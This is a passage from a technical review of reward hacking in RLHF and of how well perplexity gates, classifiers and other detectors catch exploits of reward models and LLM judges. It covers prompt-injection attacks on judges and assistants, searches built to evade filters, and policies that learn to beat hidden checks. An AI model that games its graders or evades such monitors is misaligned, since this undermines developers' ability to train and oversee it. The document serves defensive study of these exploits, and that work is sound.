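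A large enough reward can also outweigh the KL penalty. Switching entirely to the fluent exploits raises the reward by 5 points and the KL divergence by log(1,000), or 6.9. At β = 1 the added penalty exceeds the gain in reward, but at β = 0.5 it is only 3.45. The gate blocks outputs that fail it, however high their reward, but adds no penalty for unusual outputs that pass.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), Dai, Chen and colleagues built something close to a gate into training. Their method gives the lowest possible value to any token that the reward model's training data does not support, and leaves the value of supported tokens alone. They argue that a KL penalty, by contrast, keeps the policy close to its starting point even where the reward model is reliable. In their tests, the reward model picked the better of two responses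 75.91% of the time when the responses contained only supported tokens and 58.10% when they contained unsupported ones. This suggests that a gate should use a reference model fitted to the grader's training data instead of the starting policy. Even with such a gate, an accuracy of 76% would leave many grading errors among the accepted outputs.

### Reward models under pressure

Gao and colleagues considered whether random noise in the grader could explain why quality eventually fell in their experiments, which used no filter. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scores partly selects for noise, so each extra point of score adds Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of true quality on average. That fraction is less than one but always positive, so this kind of noise can slow improvement but can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues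 attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data.

If Gao and colleagues are right, a filter that removes unfamiliar outputs should shrink the term that makes their quality curve fall. In their best-of-n formula, halving that term's coefficient would double the peak quality and put the peak at four times the KL divergence. A peak at 19 samples per prompt would move to about 8,100. Quality would still fall past the new peak, and they did not test whether a filter reduces the coefficient at all.

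In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but the true score at any given KL divergence was no better than without a penalty. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. If the result holds more widely, β in the model above roughly measures how long a run lasts.

They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimization methods. This matters for filters because, in the worked example, a filter's effect depends on the method. Best-of-n sampling with a thousand samples chooses a fluent exploit 63% of the time and gibberish only 0.1% of the time, so blocking gibberish has almost no effect. Under the KL-penalized optimum at β = 1, the same filter raises the share of honest answers from 23% to 87%.

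Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that whether a KL penalty can control a grader's errors depends on how rare extreme rewards are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They proved that if rewards under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean reward and a KL divergence from that policy arbitrarily close to zero.

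For instance, suppose the chance of a reward above t under the starting policy is 1/t³. A new policy could produce rewards above 10,000 once in 1,000 outputs, which adds at least 10 to the mean reward with a KL divergence of about 0.02. It could get the same gain from rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the high rewards are errors, the new policy is no more useful than the starting policy. The formula for π* also fails here, because it requires the mean of exp(R/β) under the starting policy to be finite, a condition stated in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

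Capping the reward removes this problem. Limiting output length technically does too, because it leaves only finitely many outputs, but a reward model's scores could still behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters. A perplexity gate, which rejects improbable text, would help if that text received the extreme scores. Judges that answer yes or no already give bounded rewards, but policies have exploited them anyway.

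Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises true quality without bound if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and exploits violate it because their errors are large where quality is low. Without independence, even a grader whose errors average zero at every quality level can fail. In their example, quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Errors have a variance of 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and are zero otherwise. The very highest scores then go to mediocre outputs with large errors, and selecting for them brings true quality back to its average.

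Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They sampled 30,000 strings of random tokens and, for the larger model, 16,000 texts written by a chat model. A direct search on the larger model found a string that scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's usual output. Writing that string 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02, so a KL penalty would easily suppress it. They note that a stronger search might find worse strings, as training did for the reward model Zhang and colleagues attacked.

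### Can a filter make a grader safe to optimize?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a grader hackable if it ever scores a worse policy above a better one. They proved that when a policy can mix its outputs in any proportions, a grader is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true quality does, or if either the grader or true quality rates all policies equally. This result still applies after a filter is added, because the policy can still mix the outputs that remain.

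The standard is so strict that a grader can fail it while ranking every answer correctly. Suppose a bad, a decent and an excellent answer have true qualities of 0, 1 and 3, and the grader gives them 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always writes the decent answer gets a mean score of 2, while one that flips a coin between the bad and excellent answers gets 1.5. By true quality, the coin flip is better, with a mean of 1.5 compared to 1. The grader is hackable because it ranks these two policies in the wrong order, but optimizing it fully still leads to the excellent answer.

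Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable graders always exist for a finite set of policies, such as ten saved checkpoints, though a developer can't learn from this result how to build one. Their results assume a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimization. They also stress that a hackable grader doesn't necessarily lead to hacking.

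A weaker condition is enough in practice. As β approaches zero, π* concentrates on the accepted outputs with the highest score, even if they were initially improbable. A filter is therefore sufficient if, on each prompt, the best honest answer the policy can reach scores at least as high as any reachable exploit that passes the filter.

Exploits that pass the filter may still outscore typical honest work. Suppose that 1% of outputs in the worked example are excellent honest answers with a reward of 7. With gibberish blocked, the share of fluent exploits rises from 0.1% to just under 3% near β = 1, but falls to 1.3% at β = 0.5 and keeps falling at lower β as excellent answers make up more of the output. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes how training can still stall around an exploit for a while, even though the best answer scores higher, if the exploit starts out more probable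 than the best answer and scores above the policy's current average.

If a yes-or-no grader gives both a correct answer and a surviving exploit a reward of 1, the odds between them never change, and Dymetman shows that π* approaches the starting policy restricted to accepted outputs. The same filter can therefore be sufficient on easy problems and fail on hard ones. A policy that starts out solving a problem 20% of the time and writing the exploit 0.1% of the time would end with exploits in 0.5% of its answers. If it solved the problem only 0.1% of the time, half its answers would be exploits, and if it could not solve the problem at all, every answer would be an exploit.

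### What the model leaves out

The formula covers every output the starting policy could write, but training finds only what it samples, which is why exposure was a good predictor for Lyu and colleagues. One of their runs sampled 76,800 answers. If the probabilities in the worked example stayed fixed, a run of that length would produce about 77 fluent exploits but have only a 7% chance of producing any gibberish. A developer might then credit the gibberish filter with preventing gibberish that would not have appeared anyway.

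However, the probabilities change during training. If slightly strange answers get slightly more reward than normal ones, training makes them more common and can then reach stranger answers that the original policy would almost never have written. A filter that blocks the intermediate answers might prevent this even if it would miss the final exploit. The formula can't represent this effect because it describes only the end point.

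A real policy may also be unable to match π*. Dymetman shows this with a toy policy that writes three-symbol sequences, which are valid if the first and last symbols match. The best policy would spread its outputs over all nine valid sequences. The toy policy can't, because it chooses each symbol based only on the one before. At β = 0.1, it writes a single sequence, the same symbol three times, 97% of the time. Strong pressure favored the valid output that was easiest for the policy to produce reliably. A short exploit that works on every prompt is much easier to produce reliably than a correct solution to each problem, so real training may favor surviving exploits even more than the formula predicts.

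## Detection tests against fixed exploits

Fixed tests measure how many known exploits a filter catches and how many honest outputs it rejects. Most of these exploits are ordinary responses to which someone added a phrase or instruction aimed at the judge. Few come from a policy that discovered them during training, so the results apply more directly to cheating by people than to reward hacking.

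### A perplexity threshold and the base rate

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) searched for short phrases that raise a judge's score when appended to any text. They ran the search on a judge with 3 billion parameters, using only 40 summaries and 24 dialogue responses. Four appended words raised that judge's mean rating of overall summary quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5, and its rating of dialogue responses from 2.93 to 4.63. Some of the phrases also worked on other judges, including GPT-3.5.

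Raina and colleagues then checked whether perplexity under Mistral-7B could separate attacked texts from clean ones. Each text appeared in the test set twice, once clean and once with the phrase. For each phrase, they report the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of attacked texts that are flagged). The best F1 values range from about 0.7 to 0.8, and they conclude that perplexity is fairly effective.

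That conclusion is too generous, because when half the texts are attacks, a filter that flags everything already has an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1).

Precision and recall on a balanced set determine the false-alarm rate. For a four-word phrase aimed at ratings of summary consistency, the filter's precision was 0.679 and its recall was 0.819. Given 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean texts, it would flag 819 of the attacked ones. Those would make up 67.9% of about 1,206 flags, so the other 387 would fall on clean texts, a false-alarm rate of about 39%.

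In practice, far fewer than half of all texts are attacks. If p is the share of attacked texts, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

When p is 1%, 10,000 texts include 100 attacks. The filter flags 82 of them and about 3,830 clean texts, so only 2% of its flags are correct. The table gives the same calculation for two other phrases.

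| Phrase | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clean texts flagged | Correct flags at a 1% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words, overall summary quality | 0.539 | 0.988 | 0.70 | 85% | 1.2% |
| Four words, summary consistency | 0.679 | 0.819 | 0.74 | 39% | 2.1% |
| Four words, overall dialogue quality | 0.785 | 0.851 | 0.82 | 23% | 3.6% |

These thresholds maximize F1 on an artificial mixture, so no developer would use them. A higher threshold would flag fewer clean texts but miss more attacks. The gate also averaged perplexity over the whole text, which dilutes the effect of a few odd words.

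### Readable exploits pass

Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, tested a perplexity gate under more favorable conditions, with a sliding window of ten tokens and a threshold set to flag at most 5% of ordinary responses. When they appended one of the phrases from Raina and colleagues to answers by Command R7B, a small chat model, the gate missed only 4% of the altered answers. Even if only 1% of responses were attacks, about 16% of its flags would be correct. The narrow window probably explains much of the improvement, although the texts were different too.

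They ran the same gate on five other ways to raise a judge's score. Four of them edit a finished answer: making it longer, adding a claim that most people would give it the top rating, adding an invented book citation, or showing the judge a polished version after the original. For the fifth, they trained a second model with reinforcement learning to write instructions for Command R7B, using the judge's score as the reward. Command R7B then wrote its answers under those instructions, and the answers were not edited. The judge gave unmodified answers a mean score of 7.29 on a scale of 1 to 10.

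| Attack | Change in judge's score | Missed by the gate | Flagged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | +0.02 | 91% | 49% |
| Claim of popularity | +0.03 | 93% | 100% |
| Invented citation | +0.11 | 88% | 96% |
| Appended phrase | +0.12 | 4% | 97% |
| Original plus polished version | +0.32 | 66% | 95% |
| Trained instructions | +0.64 | 90% | 14% |

The gate reliably caught just one attack, and that attack hardly raised the score. The gate missed 90% of the answers produced by the strongest attack, close to the 95% that a gate with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss by chance. Although the human annotators knew what kinds of attack to expect, they flagged 14% of those answers, compared with 12% of unmodified ones.

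In a blind comparison, people rated these answers about the same as the unmodified ones, at 6.24 and 6.22 on average. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the judge was rewarding neater layout, with headed paragraphs and more structured reasoning. Although they did not train the instructions to evade a filter, the answers passed because an ordinary chat model wrote them, so they read like ordinary answers.

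People flagged every claim of popularity, while the perplexity gate caught 7%, so a classifier pre-screen might catch more of them. Blocking these claims would achieve little with this judge, though.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports a similar split between readable and unreadable attacks. It tests a perplexity filter that protects an assistant, not a grader. The attacker emails the user hidden instructions, and the attack succeeds if the assistant follows them and sends out private data, such as the user's passport number. One search method produced suffixes of random tokens, and two others produced natural language. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest emails, the filter caught 75% of the random suffixes aimed at Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% of those aimed at Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the natural-language attacks on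 either model. Measuring perplexity over a window of 20 tokens gave the best results, catching 81% of the random suffixes with almost no false alarms and about 90% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on fluent attacks against chat models. The filter flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 of them were successful attacks. Perplexity depends only on the text and the reference model, so a perplexity filter in front of a grader would miss such fluent text too, even though graders and assistants face different attackers.

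### Filters that reject almost everything

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures on cost. It introduces a benchmark called RobustJudge and compares filters on machine translation, using 100 items for each of six directions: Chinese, German and Yoruba into English, and the reverse. For each item, a language model wrote a deliberately poor translation, which the researchers checked by hand. An attack then altered that translation, and a judge scored the result.

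An attack counts as successful if the judge's score rises by more than a separate measure of translation quality does, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. This standard is lenient, because a poor translation whose score goes from 2 to 3 out of 10 can count as a success, and so can one whose score stays the same while the attack makes the text worse. By this standard, attacks succeeded 59.7% of the time without a filter.

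The tests covered a plain perplexity filter, a windowed perplexity filter, and a language model prompted to detect attacks. Flagged text never reached the judge. The last column of the table shows the share of successful attacks that each filter let through, which is the remaining attack success rate divided by 59.7%, the rate without a filter.

| Filter | Attack success | Honest inputs accepted | Successful attacks let through |
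|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain perplexity | 27.7% | 43% | 46% |
| Windowed perplexity | 21.7% | 40% | 36% |
| LLM detector | 27.3% | 67% | 46% |

The plain perplexity filter cut attack success by more than half, but it rejected honest inputs at least as often as it rejected successful attacks. Rejecting 57% of all inputs at random would have worked just as well. The windowed version was only slightly better than chance. The LLM detector accepted 67% of honest inputs and 46% of successful attacks, so passing it multiplies the odds that an input is honest by about 1.5. That is a small gain given that it rejects a third of honest inputs.

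Li, Xu and colleagues combine the two errors by averaging the remaining attack success rate with the share of honest inputs rejected, so lower is better. The LLM detector scored best of the eight defenses they compared, at 30.3%, but a judge with no filter would score 29.9%, so on this measure none of the eight would beat using no filter. The equal weights are arbitrary, and a developer who worries more about exploits than about rejected honest answers could still prefer the detector.

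The acceptance rates behind these averages varied widely across the six directions, with a standard deviation of 23 points for plain perplexity, 25 for windowed perplexity and 30 for the LLM detector. The difference between 43% and 40% is therefore not meaningful, and the detector may have accepted nearly every honest input in some directions and fewer than half in others. The sample may also have been very small, since as few as five honest inputs per direction could produce exactly these means and standard deviations.

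The windows may have been too long to help, since each covered five sentences, while Alazraki and colleagues used windows of ten tokens. The translation results may also not carry over to other tasks. When a judge compared an attacked answer with the reference answer, it failed to prefer the reference 35% of the time for translation but 74% for code summaries.

An earlier benchmark, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), also found that perplexity filters missed many attacks and that a language model prompted to detect them missed fewer. The language model detector requires an extra model call for every response, which may be acceptable when the grader is also a large model.

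### Why honest answers set off filters

An honest answer can be unpredictable because it contains information. Suppose an answer includes a three-digit number that the tokenizer treats as one token. A reference model that can't work out the number gives each possibility a probability of about one in a thousand, so the perplexity at that token is about 1,000 whether the number is right or wrong. Variable names, web addresses and chemical formulas also raise perplexity in this way.

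Narrow windows make this worse. If ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 12, a ten-token window with four such numbers has a perplexity of about 70. Ten-token windows catch short nonsense phrases well, but they would also flag a row of figures in a correct solution. Standard blocks of code, by contrast, are highly predictable, so a single threshold can be too strict in one part of a program and too loose in another.

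The subject of the text also matters. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured perplexity in documents that a question-answering system retrieves. Under Llama-2-7B, honest financial passages averaged 20.1 (standard deviation 13.9), while honest passages from a general-knowledge dataset averaged 13.3. A threshold that suits the general passages would reject many of the financial ones. It would also miss the planted documents in the financial set, which averaged 11.4.

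Rare languages are a problem for the filter because a reference model trained on little Yoruba predicts even excellent Yoruba badly. That would fit the spread across directions in RobustJudge, although the published averages don't show which directions did worst. A developer could set a separate threshold for each language and type of content, but would need honest samples of every type and a reliable way to tell the types apart.

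A classifier's mistakes depend on its training and its prompt. The Google DeepMind team used ShieldGemma, a model fine-tuned to find unsafe content, to check whether the assistant had obeyed an instruction in an email. It wrongly flagged 82% of honest cases with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 31% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The honest emails were spam, and the Gemini report suggests that they resembled the unsafe content ShieldGemma was trained to flag. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports a similar problem with a prompted language model, which raised many false alarms on datasets with sensitive content and none on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

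Detection rates also depend on how the detector's prompt is worded. In another of the Google DeepMind tests, the assistant's own model decided whether its input contained an attack, and its detection rate ranged from 23% to 82% across three descriptions of an attack. A published detection rate for "an LLM detector" is therefore a result for one prompt on one dataset.

### Several filters together

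Since each filter misses different attacks, a developer might run several and reject whatever any of them flags. Maloyan and Namiot tested this with their perplexity check, a list of patterns that match typical injected instructions, and their RoBERTa classifier. Their attacks are all designed to make the judge return a chosen score. The table shows how often each attack escaped detection. The last column is the product of the three separate rates, which is the expected escape rate if the filters' misses were independent.

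| Attack | Perplexity | Patterns | Classifier | All three | All three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to the judge | 45.3% | 32.1% | 39.8% | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Order after a string of rare words | 38.2% | 42.5% | 45.6% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Order within relevant-looking text | 52.7% | 58.3% | 61.2% | 35.6% | 18.8% |
| Text optimized against the judge | 58.4% | 63.7% | 67.5% | 42.1% | 25.1% |

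Together, the three filters caught more attacks than any one of them alone. But they tended to miss the same attacks, so two to three times as many got through as would have if their misses were independent. Text that the search optimized for its effect on the judge got through most often, even though Maloyan and Namiot describe the search as using feedback from the judge, not from the filters.

The perplexity check caught about half of the direct orders, even though they are in plain English, while none of the natural-language attacks on Gemini were caught. Strict settings are a likely reason for the difference. The check flags a text if perplexity varies much between its windows, so an honest answer that moves from prose to figures could easily trigger it. None of the study's four metrics measures false alarms, so we don't know how many honest answers the check would wrongly flag.

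False alarms add up when filters are combined. If three filters each independently reject 5% of honest answers, together they reject about 14%. Filters that tend to make the same errors would reject fewer honest answers than this, but they would also catch fewer attacks.

### The best exploit and the average one

A filter's catch rate is an average over a collection of exploits, but one working exploit is enough for an optimizer. The Gemini report shows how much the average can differ from the result for the best exploit. For Gemini 2.0, the Google DeepMind team generated fewer than twenty attack texts with each search method, without a filter. They then added a perplexity filter with a 1% false-alarm rate and measured the success of the best text from each method.

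| Search method | Best text, no filter | Best text, perplexity gate |
|---|---|---|
| Random-token suffixes | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Natural language, tree search | 100% | 99.8% |
| Natural language, actor–critic search | 96.8% | 65.4% |

The result for random suffixes shows that an attack can succeed even when a filter catches most of its attempts. Perplexity filtering caught roughly 70% of random suffixes on Gemini 1.5, although the model versions differ, so the comparison is loose. If a filter catches each text with a probability of 75%, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all of twenty texts is 0.3%. At least one text will almost certainly pass, and here at least one of those that passed worked nearly every time.

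A fixed test can show that a filter is inadequate more easily than it can show that one is sufficient. If a filter passes 90% of a strong exploit's outputs before anyone has tried to evade it, no further test is needed to show that it is inadequate. A perfect catch rate is much weaker evidence that a filter is sufficient. Catching all of 300 exploits is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1% for exploits of the same type, and a training run that samples tens of thousands of answers could find those misses. The test also doesn't measure the miss rate for other types. Raina and colleagues and Li, Xu and colleagues both leave attacks designed to evade the filter to future work.

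A filter's false-alarm rate is more dependable than its detection rate because honest writers don't usually try to trigger the filter. But it applies only to outputs like those in the test, and a policy's honest answers change during training. A developer who measures false alarms on short answers at the start of a run would have to measure them again once the policy writes long solutions full of code and figures.

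## Tests in which the search adapts to the filter

In the worked example above, a search for the highest score would return gibberish every time, and a perplexity gate would catch all of it. If the developer repeated the search with the gate in place, the search would return fluent exploits, which still outscore honest answers. An adaptive test repeats the search this way, and a filter with a perfect score on a fixed test can fail an adaptive one.

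In earlier work on image classifiers, many researchers proposed detectors for manipulated images. Jain and colleagues recount that later attacks broke those detectors, even when the attacker did not know the detector's weights. They also cite theoretical results implying that a strong detector should be as hard to find as a classifier that itself resists manipulation. If that carries over to graders, a filter that stops every exploit would be about as hard to build as a grader without exploits.

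### A search that also minimizes perplexity

In 2023, Jain and colleagues ran this kind of test on filters for chat models, searching for a suffix that makes a model answer a harmful request. With no filter, requests with the suffix succeeded 79% and 96% of the time on the two models used in the search. The windowed perplexity filter caught every request with a suffix, and the plain perplexity filter missed only 1% of the prompts for one other model.

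They then gave the search a combined loss to minimize,

L = (1 − α) L_attack + α L_perplexity,

where α sets the weight on low perplexity. At α = 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the plain filter and about 20% passed the windowed one. But the suffixes had lost most of their force, and requests with a suffix succeeded about as often as requests without one. Larger values of α made the attack weaker still.

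The windowed filter was harder to pass because the ordinary words of the request could not offset strange ones in the suffix. With ten-token windows, a 20-token suffix always fills at least one window, and the search has to keep every window below the limit.

Jain and colleagues also tried suffixes of 10 and 5 tokens, again at α = 0.1, because a shorter suffix shares more of its windows with ordinary words. The last column is the product of the two measured rates, which assumes that passing the filter does not make a suffix less effective.

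| Suffix length | Attack succeeds | Passes ten-token windows | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the filter works even against an attacker who knows about it, at least with the optimizers of 2023. The ten-token result makes this less convincing. Although the 20-token attack did no better than a request without a suffix, the ten-token attack did considerably better and passed the filter almost twice as often. The filter also wrongly flagged about one ordinary query in ten. Jain and colleagues call that loss untenable and suggest sending flagged prompts to other defenses instead of discarding them. Similarly, a developer could send flagged answers to a slower, more careful grader.

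Their result is a poor guide to reinforcement learning, though. A token search easily finds gibberish that gets too high a score from the grader, but then has trouble making it fluent enough to pass the filter. A policy already writes fluent text, so most of its outputs pass the filter before training begins, and it only has to find one that the grader scores too highly.

Searches have also improved. The attack prompts in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) had perplexities comparable to those of ordinary user prompts. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a trivial edit lowered the perplexity of planted documents to 14.4, below the average for clean ones. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) built a limit on improbable text into the test, which allows a fair comparison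 between attacks that differ in fluency.

### A hand-written response that passes

An exploit can also pass a perplexity filter without any adaptation. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", which return the same text for every prompt, on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's. Constant responses that praised themselves or ordered the judge to choose them won less than 1% of comparisons. A hand-written response that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt won 76.8% after the benchmark's correction for answer length, and 59.5% without it. The best verified model at the time had a corrected win rate of 57.5%.

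Zheng and colleagues then measured the response's perplexity with GPT-2 in windows of 32 tokens. They set the threshold at the highest value in any of the reference model's own answers, so that the filter would flag none of those. The hand-written response fell below the threshold, though no one had optimized it against the filter. It probably passed because structured text is predictable, even when it has nothing to do with the prompt.

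That threshold was lenient, since the strangest passage in hundreds of answers determined it. A lower one might have caught the response while also rejecting some honest answers, but Zheng and colleagues tested only this one. Other simple checks might have worked better. A rule could look for the headings of the judge's prompt inside an answer, or for identical answers to different prompts. The check for identical answers would fail if the exploit were attached to a real answer. When Zheng and colleagues appended the exploit to GPT-3.5's normal answers and optimized it, the win rate rose above 90%.

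An experiment by Li and colleagues gives a rough idea of what happens when a format validator requires a worked solution. They took short strings that had fooled judges when submitted as whole answers and appended them to complete but incorrect solutions. Omni-Judge, which had been among the easiest to fool, still accepted 58% of these, and a small Llama judge accepted 27.5%. The Qwen and Gemma judges accepted at most 23%, and two judges trained for grading accepted none. Requiring a full solution seems to help a lot with some judges. But the search had optimized the strings as whole answers, so a search that optimized them as additions to full solutions might fool the judges more often.

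The null-model study also shows how a fixed test can make a grader look safe. With two Llama-3 models as judges, the known exploit, a hand-written response, won only 2.9% and 0.4% of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues then added a prefix and improved it by random search on a few public instructions, without using the benchmark's own. The win rates rose to 95.4% and 95.1%.

In another test, the search used only reworded versions of the judge's prompt, as if the benchmark's developers had kept the real one private. The resulting exploit still won 92.1% of comparisons under the real prompt.

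### JudgeDeceiver and three detectors

*Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents JudgeDeceiver, an attack which searches for a short text that makes an LLM judge choose the answer containing it over competing answers. Two terms of the search objective favor the desired verdict, and a third penalizes the perplexity of the added text. In the first version of the paper, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the perplexity term and 98% without it.

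Optimizing for low perplexity therefore seems to barely weaken the attack here, whereas it made the attack on chat models nearly useless. One likely reason is that the attack only has to make a judge pick the wrong option from a short list, while it has to make a chat model abandon a trained refusal. The comparison covers only one question and one judge, Mistral-7B, and includes no filter. The published example with the perplexity term still reads as broken English, so the one-point difference reflects only the effect of adding the term at the chosen weight. Having to pass a strict filter could weaken the attack more.

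In the final version of the paper, Shi and colleagues tested perplexity detection, windowed perplexity detection and known-answer detection, and judged all three insufficient. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) report in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, that the detectors missed between 40% and 100% of the attacks. In their summary table, the known-answer and perplexity defenses missed at least 70%. These figures are consistent if the 40% is for the windowed filter, which would fit the results on chat models.

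It is hard to tell how bad these figures are without false-alarm rates. A filter that misses 40% of attacks and flags 1% of honest answers could help find cheats on a leaderboard. If the same filter were used in front of a grader during training, many exploits would still be rewarded, and the policy could build on them.

Known-answer detection tests how a text affects a language model, not how the text looks. The detector instructs the model to repeat a secret code and then shows it the text. If the model fails to repeat the code, the text probably contains an instruction that the model followed instead, and the detector flags it. According to *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025), this approach consistently outperforms traditional methods. But JudgeDeceiver optimizes its text to tip a comparison between answers, so the text may have no effect in the detector's prompt,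 which contains no comparison. The detector would probably miss an exploit like "Thought process:", which contains no instruction.

Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, propose a different check. It grades each answer twice, once against the true reference and once against a deliberately false one, and treats the answer as an attack if the grader accepts it both times. This could catch a fluent exploit as easily as a strange one. Suppose a grader accepts an exploit with probability a, whatever the reference is, and its two verdicts are independent. The exploit then earns a reward with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25%. For the "{" that one grader accepted 63% of the time, the rate would fall to 23%, or lower if the grader tends to give the same verdict twice.

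The check requires a reference answer and a second call to the grader with a false reference, and it covers only what Liu and colleagues call blind attacks, which are written without regard to the true answer. A policy might get around it by listing several plausible results. A grader that accepts a list whenever one item matches would accept it against the true reference and usually reject it against the false one.

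### Using the search to retrain the grader

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses an adaptive search to improve the grader. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a policy by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model scores above its average for ordinary responses but a second reward model scores low. Strong disagreement between the two models suggests that a response is unlike their training data and probably bad.

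The attacks targeted three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the policy's response higher than an ordinary one but the evaluator preferred the ordinary one. Human annotators judged 50 pairs per method, and two language models judged a larger set.

| Reward model | Success, human judgment | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B | Example of what it overrated |
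|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repetition of the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish inside a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Text without punctuation |

When ordinary training continued for three times as many steps as it took to reach the best policy, it produced successful attacks only 18% to 24% of the time, by human judgment. A developer who collects exploits from ordinary runs could therefore miss most of what a dedicated search finds.

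Bukharin and colleagues did not test input filters, but their examples suggest how each kind would perform. An answer that repeats the prompt is fluent and in the right language, so only a check for copying would catch it. Text without punctuation is also readable, and its perplexity might be only moderately high. A windowed perplexity filter would probably catch gibberish in the middle of a long answer. A classifier pre-screen might do worse on the gibberish, since Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the reward model in that example, while human annotators confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may also fool language-model judges.

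The retraining experiments used smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. The researchers added about 1,000 pairs, each with an ordinary response marked as better than an exploit, to the preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, searched it for exploits, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the resulting model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional one. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose slightly from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Using more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar to one another.

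The failed search after the second round is encouraging, but it was the same type of search that had produced the training data. It also depends on disagreement between two reward models, so it would miss any exploit that both overrate. Li and colleagues tested a retrained Omni-Judge on 3,954 newly discovered strings. At least one of them fooled it on about 12% of problems, compared with 10% for an older set held out from training. They also trained policies against a retrained Qwen3-30B, and none of 20 runs collapsed, while 8 of 20 did with the original judge. In contrast, removing special markers from an answer and normalizing its spacing before passing it to Qwen3-30B didn't help. The judge's acceptance rate for the exploit strings went from 96% to 97%.

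Disagreement between reward models could also serve as an input filter. In a simulated setting, Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and true quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong one among the responses from their search (−0.70). Such a filter might catch extreme exploits, but the ordinary answers it flagged would be about as good as the ones it passed. Their search also shows that a policy can learn to control the scores of two reward models at once, and a policy that learned to raise both could pass a fixed disagreement filter.

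### When the policy cannot see the filter

A developer might object that these attackers knew about the defense, while a policy in training never sees the filter's code or threshold. Reinforcement learning does not require that knowledge. If a flagged output earns zero, the policy's reward is F(y)R(y), in the same notation as before. The direction of the basic update is

E[F(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y)],

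where ∇ log π(y) is the change to the policy that makes output y more probable. The calculation needs only the final reward of each sampled output. It works even if the filter is secret and gives nothing but a yes or no.

A filter's catch rate can fall during training even if the filter doesn't change. Suppose a fixed test before training measures a 99% catch rate for an exploit, because only 1% of its occurrences use a wording that passes the filter. If each training step makes rewarded outputs 10% more probable relative to unrewarded ones, half of the occurrences will pass after about 48 steps, and 99% after about 96.

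Adv-RM provides some evidence that policies learn such hidden conditions. Its policy received a different reward depending on whether the target model's score exceeded a threshold, and it learned to exceed the threshold from the reward alone. When Bukharin and colleagues removed this condition, the success rate by their strict standard dropped from 93% to zero. However, the reward also increased with the score below the threshold, so the policy could approach the threshold gradually. If a filter gives every flagged output zero, the reward doesn't indicate which flagged outputs are closer to passing.

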